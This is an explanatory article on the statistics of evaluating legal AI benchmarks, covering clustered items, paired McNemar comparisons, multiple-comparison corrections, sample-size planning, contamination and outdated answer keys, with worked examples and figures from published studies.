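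In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is the true accuracy a buyer wants to know. Margins based only on reruns, such as the plus-or-minus figures that Thais and colleagues give for HumRightsBench, apply to benchmark accuracy.

A few reruns are still worth doing, because they cost so little. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per item that buys the most precision on a fixed budget:

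√((V_runs × cost of an item) / (V_items × cost of a run))

If an item costs $150 of lawyers' time and an answer costs one cent, the best number of runs per item for A is about 86. But with the same budget, five runs per item would give an interval only about 4% wider. Even two or three runs will reveal many of the unstable answers, which matter to a client who asks only once. Reruns help more when a team compares two systems on the same items, because prediction noise is then usually larger than data noise, as Wang found.

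### Several items from one case

Items from one seed case share an authority and often most of their facts, so a system that gets one right will probably get the others right too. Such a group of items is a cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between a system's results on two items in it. A ρ of 0 means the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on the other, while a ρ of 1 means the system gets every item in a cluster right or every item wrong. If a system's accuracy is 65% and ρ is 0.4, it has a 79% chance of getting an item right when it got another item in the same cluster right, and a 39% chance when it got the other item wrong.

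When each case supplies *m* items, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would produce an equally precise score. The table applies the Wilson formula to this smaller number, assuming a ρ of 0.4 and a score of 65%.

| Cases × items per case | Items | Design effect | Worth in independent items | 95% interval |
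|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 × 1 | 120 | 1.0 | 120 | 56% to 73% |
| 60 × 2 | 120 | 1.4 | 86 | 54% to 74% |
| 12 × 10 | 120 | 4.6 | 26 | 46% to 80% |
| 60 × 10 | 600 | 4.6 | 130 | 56% to 73% |

So 600 items from 60 cases give a result hardly more precise than 120 items from 120 cases. As the number of items per case grows, the set approaches the equivalent of 60 / 0.4, or 150, independent items. Going from two items per case to ten would mean checking another 480 items, which takes 240 to 480 hours at 30 to 60 minutes each, and would add the equivalent of about 45 independent items. The team would gain as much by checking 62 items on 31 new cases. Even if finding those cases doubled the time per item, the total time would be much lower.

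The correlation can also be negative. The two items about the mother's depression have opposite answers, so a system that merely associates the 2022 judgment with "yes" tends to get one right and the other wrong. If enough pairs split this way, ρ would fall below zero and the 120 items would give a more precise estimate of accuracy than 120 independent ones. Two items with opposite answers are therefore likely to be more informative than an item and its rewording.

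### Clustered standard errors

A team doesn't have to assume a value for ρ once it has results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

clustered error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the overall score. The sum covers every pair of different items from the same case and counts each pair twice, once in each order.

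Suppose A got both items right in 31 cases, both wrong in 13 and one of each in 16, which makes 78 correct answers.

| Result in a case | Cases | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 31 | 2 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.245 | 7.6 |
| Both wrong | 13 | 2 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.845 | 11.0 |
| One right, one wrong | 16 | −2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = −0.455 | −7.3 |

The totals add up to 11.3. Dividing that by 120² gives 0.00078, and adding the ordinary variance of 0.00190 gives 0.00268. The standard error is the square root of this, 5.2 points, compared with 4.4 without accounting for clustering, so A's margin of error grows from 8.5 points to about 10.

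The correction can be much larger. RACE-H and DROP both have several questions about each passage of text. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10 times the ordinary ones on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. That implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

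Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters, because the formula uses only the cases in the set to estimate how much cases differ. With one case, the deviations from the average cancel out and the clustered standard error is exactly zero. With 12 cases of equal size, it's a few percent too small on average, and chance can easily make it a fifth too large or too small. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, say that no number of clusters is always safe. Twenty can be enough in very favourable conditions, and 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones.

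One of the worst conditions for clustered errors is having one cluster far larger than the rest. This happens in studies of US company law that group companies by state, because roughly half of all incorporations are in Delaware. A test team can avoid it by writing the same number of items for every case. MacKinnon and colleagues also describe a version of the clustered error that tends to be more reliable, which involves recalculating the result with each cluster left out in turn. Another common adjustment is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier (2.20 for 12 cases), but they warn that this is often not enough. In simulated small sets, Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely, while a Bayesian model of the clusters did not have this problem.

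### One hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of clustering. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many versions of one problem, with the details changed. A small model answered a large pool of these problems. Qiu then drew 100 problems at a time from the pool, 1,000 times for each design, and recorded how much the scores varied.

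| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the pool's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was between 13 and 14 points wide in all four designs, so readers could not tell from it that the scores in the last row were more than three times as variable as those in the first.

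A team can use a pilot to predict this before building the full set. The templates came from 100 original questions. Qiu ran a pilot on the templates from 15 of them, using four versions of each template, and found a ρ of 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the standard deviation should grow by a factor of √7.66, or about 2.8. On templates from the other 85 questions, it grew by a factor of 3.5.

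The difference arises because the supply of templates is limited. A draw of 100 templates used up much of the pool, including 40 of the 85 at the basic level, so successive draws overlapped heavily and their scores varied less than scores on entirely new templates would. When Qiu allowed for this, the predicted factor was 3.49 and the measured one 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of choosing the pilot, and predictions from single pilots were typically within 16%. Qiu recommends the plain factor of 2.8 for widening an interval meant for a much larger body of questions. Widening the intervals this way brought the share containing the pool's score back to between 93% and 98% in the three clustered designs.

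The arithmetic applies to law, but ρ may not be 0.74 there. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects, and found a median ρ of only 0.034. Versions of a template require the same reasoning with different details, while tasks from one project may share little beyond the code. Rewordings of a legal question probably behave like versions of a template. Questions on separate points from one judgment may behave more like the programming tasks. The 0.4 in the invented example is a guess between 0.034 and 0.74.

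The value also differs between systems. Among 129 systems on SWE-bench, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, and Qiu warns against using a ρ from one model to plan the test of another. The results of three earlier systems together did predict the spread for a typical new system, usually to within about 13%. A legal team can therefore learn something from the systems it has already tested. With two items per case, it only has to count the cases with one right and one wrong answer:

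ρ ≈ 1 − (share of split cases) / (2p(1 − p))

For A, 16 of the 60 cases are split and 2p(1 − p) is 0.455, so ρ is about 0.41. With only 60 pairs, the true ρ could easily be 0.2 higher or lower.

Separate seed cases can be related too. If three of the ten tort cases concern § 823(1), a system that misapplies that provision may fail all three. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the questions in every benchmark it examined fell into groups with similar text. Checking for similar wording is an easy way to find items that a lawyer should compare, though it doesn't prove that a model will get those items right or wrong together.

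### EU-Agent-Bench: 60 requests turned into 600

Few papers on legal test sets report both ordinary and clustered intervals. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a test of whether AI agents break EU law while carrying out routine office tasks. In one task, an agent at a car insurer has to summarise a video of an accident, including the relevant sounds. It fails if, for example, it turns on voice or face detection, which the researchers count as unlawful processing of personal data.

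The team wrote 60 such requests by hand, ten in each of six areas. A language model then wrote nine variations of each, with instructions to change only names, numbers and other surface details. The appendix calls each handwritten request and its nine variations a cluster. Each model attempted all 600 requests ten times, and the score is the percentage of attempts without an illegal action. The last column below is 600 divided by the design effect calculated from the two intervals.

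| Model | Score | Ordinary 95% interval | Clustered 95% interval | Worth in independent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1 to 64.5 | 46.1 to 64.5 | unclear |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 49.5 to 55.9 | 44.5 to 60.8 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 45.7 to 53.2 | 40.2 to 58.8 | 98 |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 42.8 to 48.1 | 37.4 to 53.4 | 66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 42.1 to 48.2 | 36.2 to 54.1 | 70 |
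| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 37.3 to 44.0 | 32.3 to 49.0 | 97 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 34.6 to 41.7 | 29.0 to 47.3 | 90 |

Gemini's ordinary and clustered intervals are identical. This is probably a misprint, since the clustered interval is at least 2.4 times as wide as the ordinary one for every other model. The text also wrongly gives the gap between the best and worst models as 27.4 points. The scores in the table differ by 17.2 points, and the paper's conclusion repeats those scores in rounded form.

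The 540 variations added only as much precision as 6 to 38 new requests would have. The implied ρ is between 0.57 and 0.90, which is unsurprising when the variations keep the core of each request the same. Lichkovski and colleagues also had to discard the attempts in which the models didn't use the required tool, about 70% of attempts in the worst of the six areas. They attribute these failures mainly to the variations and recommend writing more requests by hand in future work.

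Even the clustered intervals may be too narrow. The ten requests in each area share one imaginary employer, one set of instructions and one set of tools. In the data protection area, the only one the team has published, the lists of forbidden settings are also nearly identical. A model that tends to switch on voice detection could fail several of those requests for the same reason. This overlap doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know about these six scenarios, which can then be treated as fixed, like the six areas of law in the invented set. For a claim about EU law in general, each scenario is a cluster, and six clusters are too few to estimate a clustered standard error reliably.

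## Comparing systems and deciding how many questions are needed

A buyer choosing between Systems A and B needs to know how uncertain the difference between them is, and their separate intervals don't show that. B leads by 87 to 78. Both systems answered the same 120 items, so the team can compare them item by item:

| | A right | A wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B right | 66 | 21 | 87 |
| B wrong | 12 | 21 | 33 |
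| Total | 78 | 42 | 120 |

All the evidence about which system is better comes from the 33 items that only one of them got right, 21 by B and 12 by A. The 66 items that both got right and the 21 that both got wrong don't favour either system.

### The McNemar test

If the systems were equally good, each of the 33 items would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 12:

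p = 2 × [C(33, 0) + C(33, 1) + … + C(33, 12)] / 2³³ ≈ 0.16

Two equally good systems that differed on 33 items would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. This p-value is not the probability that A and B are equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05, which would require a split of at least 23 to 10 here. The results on the 120 items therefore do not show which system is better.

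The exact test is rather cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and between 10 and 100 pairs. The rate averaged 2% and never exceeded 3.7%, although the test allows up to 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the exact test's p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For A and B, it gives 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12. In one of their medical examples, a split of 16 to 6 gives 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p. Because the two versions can fall on either side of 0.05, a team should choose one before it sees the results.

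The totals alone can't provide any of these figures, because the same 78 and 87 can come from very different overlaps:

| Only B right | Only A right | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 21 | 12 | 0.16 |
| 42 | 33 | 0.36 |

A team should therefore publish the result for each item, or at least the four counts for each pair of systems. The same items tend to be hard for different systems, so comparing systems on shared items removes much of the chance variation that comes from the choice of items. Miller calls this gain from pairing "free" because it needs no new questions. If A and B had answered separate sets, each would have needed about 190 items for an equally precise comparison.

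### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that a difference is not significant, although many readers would conclude that they do. The Wilson interval is 56% to 73% for A and 64% to 80% for B. B leads by nine items, and if it had beaten A on nine items and lost to it on none, the intervals would be exactly the same but p would be 0.004.

Overlap between confidence intervals is a poor guide to whether two groups differ, even when the groups are separate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although a direct test of the difference gives p = 0.03. The guide adds that p is above 0.05 whenever one interval contains the other group's estimate. That rule holds for separate groups, but not for systems tested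 on the same items. A's interval contains B's 72.5% in every row of the table, so it can't show which row is true.

The solution is to calculate an interval for the difference itself. For small paired sets, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary item to each side of the disagreement. With *b* items that only B got right, *c* that only A did and *n* in total, it is

D ± 1.96 × √(((b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − D²)/(n + 2)), where D = (b − c)/(n + 2)

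For A and B, this range is −2 to 17 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight lead for A to a very large lead for B.

### Comparing areas of law

Each area has 20 items. A got 12 right in employment law (Wilson interval 39% to 78%) and 16 right in family law. The two areas have different items, so the results can't be paired, and Fisher's exact test applies. If A's 28 correct answers had fallen at random among the 40 items, 12 or fewer would have been in employment law about 15% of the time. Doubling this to allow for a gap in the other direction gives a p of about 0.30.

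System A scored lowest in property law, with 11 of 20 correct, but the spread between its scores in the six areas is about what luck alone would produce. If its true accuracy were 65% in every area, its lowest score would average 51% and its highest 78%. Its actual lowest and highest were 55% and 80%.

System B looks more uneven. It got 10 questions right in criminal law and 17 each in contract and property law. Comparing criminal law with either of the other two gives p = 0.04, which seems to show a real weakness in criminal law.

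### Correcting for many comparisons

Six areas can be paired in 15 ways, so someone who reports only the most striking pair has in effect made 15 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%. With ten systems there would be 150 such comparisons, plus 45 between the systems' overall scores.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below. The team orders the p-values from smallest to largest and checks each against a limit, stopping at the first failure. With *m* comparisons, the limit is 0.05/m for the smallest p-value, 0.05/(m − 1) for the next, and so on. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests ways to reduce bias in model markers, reports seven p-values. The smallest is below 0.0001, and the next two are 0.004 and 0.012. Their limits are 0.0071, 0.0083 and 0.0100, so the first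 two results pass and the third fails.

The smallest p-value among B's 15 pairs of areas is 0.04, which is above the first limit of 0.0033, so no area is significantly weaker than another. B got 17 questions right in its best areas, so its criminal law score would have been significantly lower only if it had got seven or fewer right there, a gap of at least 50 percentage points.

A team can avoid much of this penalty by choosing the comparison in advance. Suppose a criminal defence office had asked, before the test, whether B was worse at criminal law than at the other areas. B got 10 of 20 criminal law questions right and 77 of the 100 others, so p is about 0.03 and no correction is necessary. If the team noticed the low score only afterwards, it should correct for six comparisons, one for each area, and the difference would not be significant.

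No difference between A and B within a single area of the invented set can be significant after correction for testing six areas. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that an exact McNemar test needs at least six disagreements, all favouring the same system, to reach p below 0.05. The smallest gap that can be significant on *n* items is therefore 6/n, or 30 points on 20 items. With Holm's correction for six areas, the first result to pass needs at least eight such disagreements, or 40 points. The largest gap in the set is six items, in property law.

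*PolyRoute* (2026), which tests how well systems route requests in many languages, has about 26 items per language. It calculates that if two systems disagreed on a quarter of the items, the gap between them would have to be 34 points for an 80% chance of detecting it at a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. It therefore does not rank systems by language. The multiple-choice part of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also has few items per area of law, from 20 to 53, with 26 each for criminal and commercial law. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in one of those two areas, it would have to be about 43% in the other for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The paper concludes that reliability varies systematically by area. It also has free-text questions and results from 15 models, but adding models doesn't reduce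 the effect of chance in which 26 questions were chosen for criminal law.

A larger set can support some claims of this kind. In *Legal Research Bench*, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its sources check out. Averaged over 13 models, 44.2% of answers passed on the 58 health-law questions and 14.9% on the 45 family-law questions. Even if we treat these averages as the scores of a single model, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which remains significant after correction for all 28 pairs of areas. But pass rates in most of the other areas were in the low to mid-20s. The results are therefore good evidence that these models did worse on family law than on health law, but much weaker evidence that family law is the weakest of the eight areas.

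### What this does to rankings

Claude Opus 4.8 leads the *Legal Research Bench* ranking with 42.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 40.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 38.5%. Each score has a standard error of 2.4 points. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, only two of the 12 gaps between neighbours in the ranking are statistically significant, and neither remains so after correction for 12 comparisons. But Opus leads fourth-placed GLM-5.2 by 11.7 points, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. Grouping such results into tiers is safer than ranking the systems from first to thirteenth.

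Larger test sets can also fail to distinguish the leading systems when their scores are close. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applied the exact McNemar test to the top thirty entries on the 500-task SWE-bench Verified and found no statistically significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries.

Small sets can separate systems that are further apart. *PolyRoute* has 322 test items, and 55 of its 78 pairs of systems differed at p below 0.01; 48 still did after correction. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), with about 160 tasks, 34 of 36 gaps between models remained significant after a correction less strict than Holm's. The other two gaps were 1.2 and 1.9 points. That test awards partial credit, and graded scores usually vary less from task to task than right-or-wrong scores. Its margin for the smaller gap was about 4 points either way, compared with 9 for A and B. Open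 questions with a detailed marking guide may therefore separate systems with fewer items, but they introduce marking errors.

Some papers respond to the uncertainty by claiming less. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' written legal reasoning with 30 cases per dataset, tested every pair of models. Only one of its two main comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers call the ranking of the models a secondary, weakly supported observation. Their central finding doesn't depend on the ranking because it holds for each model separately.

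### Planning the number of items

The size of a set should follow from the claim the team hopes to make. For a single score *p* with a 95% margin of *m* either way,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a score near 65%, a margin of error of 10 points takes about 87 questions, and a margin of 5 points takes about 350. A 10-point margin in each of six areas takes about 520 questions in total.

Comparing two systems on the same items requires two more choices. One is the smallest difference the team wants to detect, δ. The other is the power, the chance that the test will find a difference of that size significant. The usual target is 80%. If the systems disagree on a share *d* of the items,

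n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. A and B disagreed on 33 of 120 items, so *d* is 0.275. For detecting a difference of 7.5 points, the formula gives about 380 items. Checking them would take one reviewer 190 to 380 hours at 30 to 60 minutes each.

Turned round, the formula gives the smallest difference that a set of a given size would detect 80% of the time, approximately 2.8 × √(d/n):

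| Items | Systems disagree on 10% | On 27.5% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8.1 points | 13.4 points | 16.2 points |
| 240 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| 380 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Two versions of one system usually disagree less often than systems from different companies, so the same set can detect smaller differences between them.

The formula uses a bell curve as an approximation, and the exact test needs slightly more items. The formula also assumes that the new items will be like the old ones, with the same rate of disagreement, and that the true difference is the one entered. The observed 7.5 points is only an estimate. If the true difference is 5 points, the team needs about 860 items. It is better to enter the smallest difference that would change a buyer's decision than the one observed in a pilot.

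The formula also treats items as unrelated. If the team writes two items per seed case, it should multiply the result by the design effect, calculated from the differences between the two systems' scores. With a correlation of 0.4, 380 items become about 530. The correlation in these differences can be unlike the correlation in either system's own scores. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The typical correlation within a subject was 0.001, but it was 0.036 for one pair of models next to each other in the ranking, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap between them. With hundreds of questions per subject, this higher correlation raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621.

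General-purpose calculators often give the number of items needed for each of two separate groups. Kotawala also warns against multiplying this number by one minus the correlation between the systems to allow for pairing. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 items with three of the five tools and formulas tested, but the correct number is 1,028. Kotawala doesn't claim to know how often this mistake occurs in published studies.

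Running each question several times can also help a comparison detect smaller differences. In an example by Miller with 198 questions and very unstable answers, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A team should fix the final number of questions in advance. If it starts with 120 and adds 20 at a time until p falls below 0.05, each test is another chance of a false positive. Some methods allow continuous checking, but Kotawala found that they roughly doubled the number of questions required on MMLU-Pro.

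### When the difference is not significant

The interval for the difference between A and B extends to 17 points, so a p-value of 0.16 doesn't show that they are equally good. A buyer who treated them as equal might give up a real advantage of that size.

To show that two systems are equivalent, a team has to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the plausible differences fall within that limit, usually by checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference does. If the limit is 5 points and two truly equal systems disagree on 27.5% of items, the team needs about 940 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Showing that two systems are practically the same therefore often takes more items than showing that one is better.

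When a result is not significant, the report should give the smallest difference the set could reliably detect. The researchers behind *Judging the Judges*, for example, ask readers to understand such results as "no evidence of effect at n=400", not as no effect. For the invented set, the statement could be:

> System B scored 7.5 points higher than System A on the same 120 questions (95% interval −2 to 17, mid-p = 0.12). A set of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points.

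A difference of less than 13 points can still be significant. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that a test can detect such differences but misses them more often. Here, a split of 23 to 10, a gap of just under 11 points, would have been significant. The interval is still more useful than the 13-point figure because it describes the observed difference rather than what the test could have detected.

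### What the software computes

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that does most of these calculations. The user supplies a table with one row for each combination of item and system. The library returns Wilson intervals for single scores and, for each pair of systems, the difference in scores with an interval and a p-value. It can also apply Holm's correction across all pairs and calculate intervals that allow for clusters.

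As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. A paired analysis might have found more of the gaps significant.

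Two of the library's methods need care with a small set. Its power function uses a formula for separate groups, which would give a requirement of about 600 items to compare A and B instead of 380, though a simulation option can account for shared items. The library also uses the bootstrap to calculate the interval for a paired difference, and Arawjo found bootstrap intervals too narrow for paired right-or-wrong answers even with 100 items.

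Arawjo's package, evalstats, uses the mid-p test and the Bonett–Price interval, and groups systems that it can't separate into bands. It also replaces Holm's correction with methods that lose less power when many comparisons share the same items. Kotawala's llm-power calculates how many items a paired comparison needs. Ovcharov's *Multi-Legal-Bench* shows that a legal benchmark can adopt these methods without much trouble. It compares every pair of models on each task with exact McNemar tests and Holm's correction.

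### Matching claims to numbers of items

The question counts below give an 80% chance of a significant result if the scenario in the second column is true. They assume that the questions are unrelated and the answer key is correct. Exact tests need somewhat more questions. The first three rows use one-sided tests because they only check whether a system is above the mark.

| Claim | Assumed truth | Items needed |
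|---|---|---|
| Better than guessing (25%) | Accuracy is 40% | About 60 |
| Above a pass mark of 60% | Accuracy is 70% | About 140 |
| Above a pass mark of 60% | Accuracy is 65% | About 580 |
| B is better than A | 7.5 points apart, disagreeing on 27.5% of items | About 380 |
| B is better than A | 5 points apart, disagreeing on 27.5% of items | About 860 |
| Weaker in one area than in another, both named in advance | 60% against 80% | About 80 in each area |
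| Weaker in one area than in another, found by comparing all six | 60% against 80% | About 150 in each area, 900 in total |

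## What a score says about legal work

Interval formulas treat the items as a random sample from a wider set of questions. A team that picks its items by hand does not have such a sample, so it has to explain what System A's interval of 56% to 73% refers to.

One option is to report benchmark accuracy, which treats the 120 items as the only questions of interest. In the earlier example, where A had an even chance of answering each of 36 items correctly, the margin for a single run would be about 4.9 points instead of 8.5. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends this approach for auditing a fixed bank of items or comparing two models on the same problems. It would also suit a legal aid office with a list of the 120 questions its clients ask most. But the result does not support claims about other questions.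 As NIST points out, two models can differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider body of similar questions.

If the writers drew their seed cases at random from a named source, such as the chapters of a commentary, the interval also applies to the rest of that source, for questions written in the same way. The interval is narrower when the seeds make up a large share of the source. For example, 60 seeds from a list of 150 cases are 40% of the list, which reduces the standard error by up to 23%.

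Most hand-picked sets fit neither description, and their intervals refer to an imagined population of similar questions that nobody can list or sample from. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on using models to select papers for systematic reviews, raises a related problem. Researchers who have results for every abstract in a review already have the whole population, so they need to say which wider population an interval describes.

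The population is best understood as the questions this team would have written if it had repeated the work with other cases. The interval shows how much the score would vary between such repeats. Any claim about legal questions in general is at least that uncertain, because the interval leaves out the effect of the team's taste in questions.

That effect can be large. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic study in which a Thomson Reuters legal research tool hallucinated (made things up) on 33% of queries. The company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of 10%. Even if the study had used only 200 queries, its 95% interval would run from 27% to 40%, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, but outsiders can't tell because they don't know how the company built its test.

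A team can check for this by asking other lawyers to write 30 questions without seeing the first set. But the margin of error on 30 questions is about 17 points, so only a large difference would show.

### Right answers without the right provision

A lawyer has to know which provision supports the advice, and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure that, however precise it is. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Hsien-Jyh Liao tested this separately on 118 civil-law and 120 criminal-law questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar exams. Four models answered each question five times. Liao asked them to reason step by step but didn't ask for citations. They usually cited statutes anyway, and a program checked whether the governing provision was among those cited.

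| Model | Civil: accuracy | Provision cited when right | When wrong | Criminal: accuracy | Provision cited when right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 11% | 9% | 64% | 34% | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 5% | 10% | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 12% | 6% | 45% | 39% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 75% | 55% | 48% | 69% | 65% | 67% |

In criminal law, the models cited the governing provision about as often when their answer was wrong as when it was right. A correct answer was therefore almost no evidence that the model had found the right law. Counting only responses with both the right answer and the right provision would lower Qwen's criminal-law score from 69% to 45% and GPT-4o-mini's from 45% to 18%.

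The models' citations seem to have had little to do with how they chose their answers. On one inheritance question, Gemma chose the correct option in all five runs, but none of its 15 citations was to the governing article. When Liao added a sentence telling the models that they need not name an article if unsure, the share of responses citing an article in civil law fell from between 71% and 90% to about 5% for three of them, while their accuracy changed by less than a point.

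The matching was strict, so citing another relevant article counted as a miss. So did citing nothing, although the models weren't asked for citations. Even excluding responses without citations, 32% to 80% of the correct answers cited only other provisions, depending on the model and subject. The test covers four fairly small or old models that could not look anything up, and Liao leaves open whether stronger ones would do better. With about 120 questions per subject, the percentages in the table could easily be off by ten points or more.

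### Questions from people without lawyers

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks measure the best case, because a lawyer has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. About three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer. Surveyed judges and court clerks report that these people often leave out important facts or bury them in a long story.

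To imitate this, Lou and Shin drew 100 English four-option questions at random from LEXam and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. They distorted the questions in two ways:

- They put a typo in every fourth, third or second word.
- They added irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery, either in blocks of 10 or 30 before and after the question, or in pairs between its sentences and options.

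The models generally did worse on the distorted questions, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin show the accuracies only in charts, so the size of each drop is hard to judge. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points. Counts of the questions each model gained and lost would allow a more sensitive test. If typos changed the outcome on 20 questions, 15 losses and five gains would be significant (p = 0.04), but 14 losses and six gains would not (p = 0.12).

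Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point and draw no firm conclusions from it. The models are small and dated, and few people misspell every second word. Scenery is probably easier to ignore than a tenant's account of every argument with the landlord. The distorted questions also contain all the legally relevant facts, some of which a real person might leave out. LexPilot tests the effect of missing facts more directly by removing a decisive fact from a consultation.

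### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that a model saw the items or their keys during training. If it memorised a share *c* of the answers and has accuracy *a* on the rest, it will score

c + (1 − c) × a

If System A had memorised a fifth of the answers, its 65% would imply an accuracy of only 56% on the others.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in SARA, a US tax-law set published in 2020. They asked models to pick the original wording of an item from a set that included paraphrases, and corrected for guessing and for a tendency to choose certain answer positions. Their lowest estimates of contamination ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

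They also changed the numbers in the cases, the tax rules, or both. A program that applies the rules calculated the new answers. The table shows percent accuracy on yes-or-no questions that require calculation.

| Method | Original | New case figures | New rule figures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers directly | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 answers directly | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-5 translates the case and a program calculates | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

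GPT-5's fall of 25 points is too large to be luck on a set of about 100 cases, and memorization is a plausible cause. But some of the new questions may also be harder, because where the case figures changed, the false statements gave a tax bill only 1% to 5% away from the correct one. When GPT-5 had to calculate the tax itself, changing both sets of figures lowered its score by only six points, from 80% to 74%.

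Writing new questions keeps a test set out of training data at first. Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied how Thai bar examiners marked answers to three questions. The examiners had written the questions and model answers specially, so no model could have found them online beforehand. After publication, however, people copy test sets into other datasets and discussion forums, and even sets with restricted access can leak into training data indirectly, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

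### Keys that go out of date

New law can make an answer key wrong after publication. Akarajaradwong and colleagues based NitiBench, a Thai test set, on the law as it stood in 2024. Its main part has 3,729 questions, and two years later 2.3% of the citations in that part were out of date. At that rate, about three of the 120 invented items would need rechecking after two years.

Some amendments change a law's wording without changing the answer. In the newer NitiBench+, this is true of 331 of the 759 items on amended law. For example, Thailand's rule on dividing marital property now refers to each spouse instead of the man and the woman, but each still gets half. In the other 428 items, the rule itself changed. On those, models scored 0.45 points lower, out of 10, when given the current text than when given the text the court had applied. On the items where only the wording changed, they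 did equally well with both texts.

Over a longer period, far more answers can become outdated. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) reports that a third of the legal answers in its collection now cite a law no longer in force.

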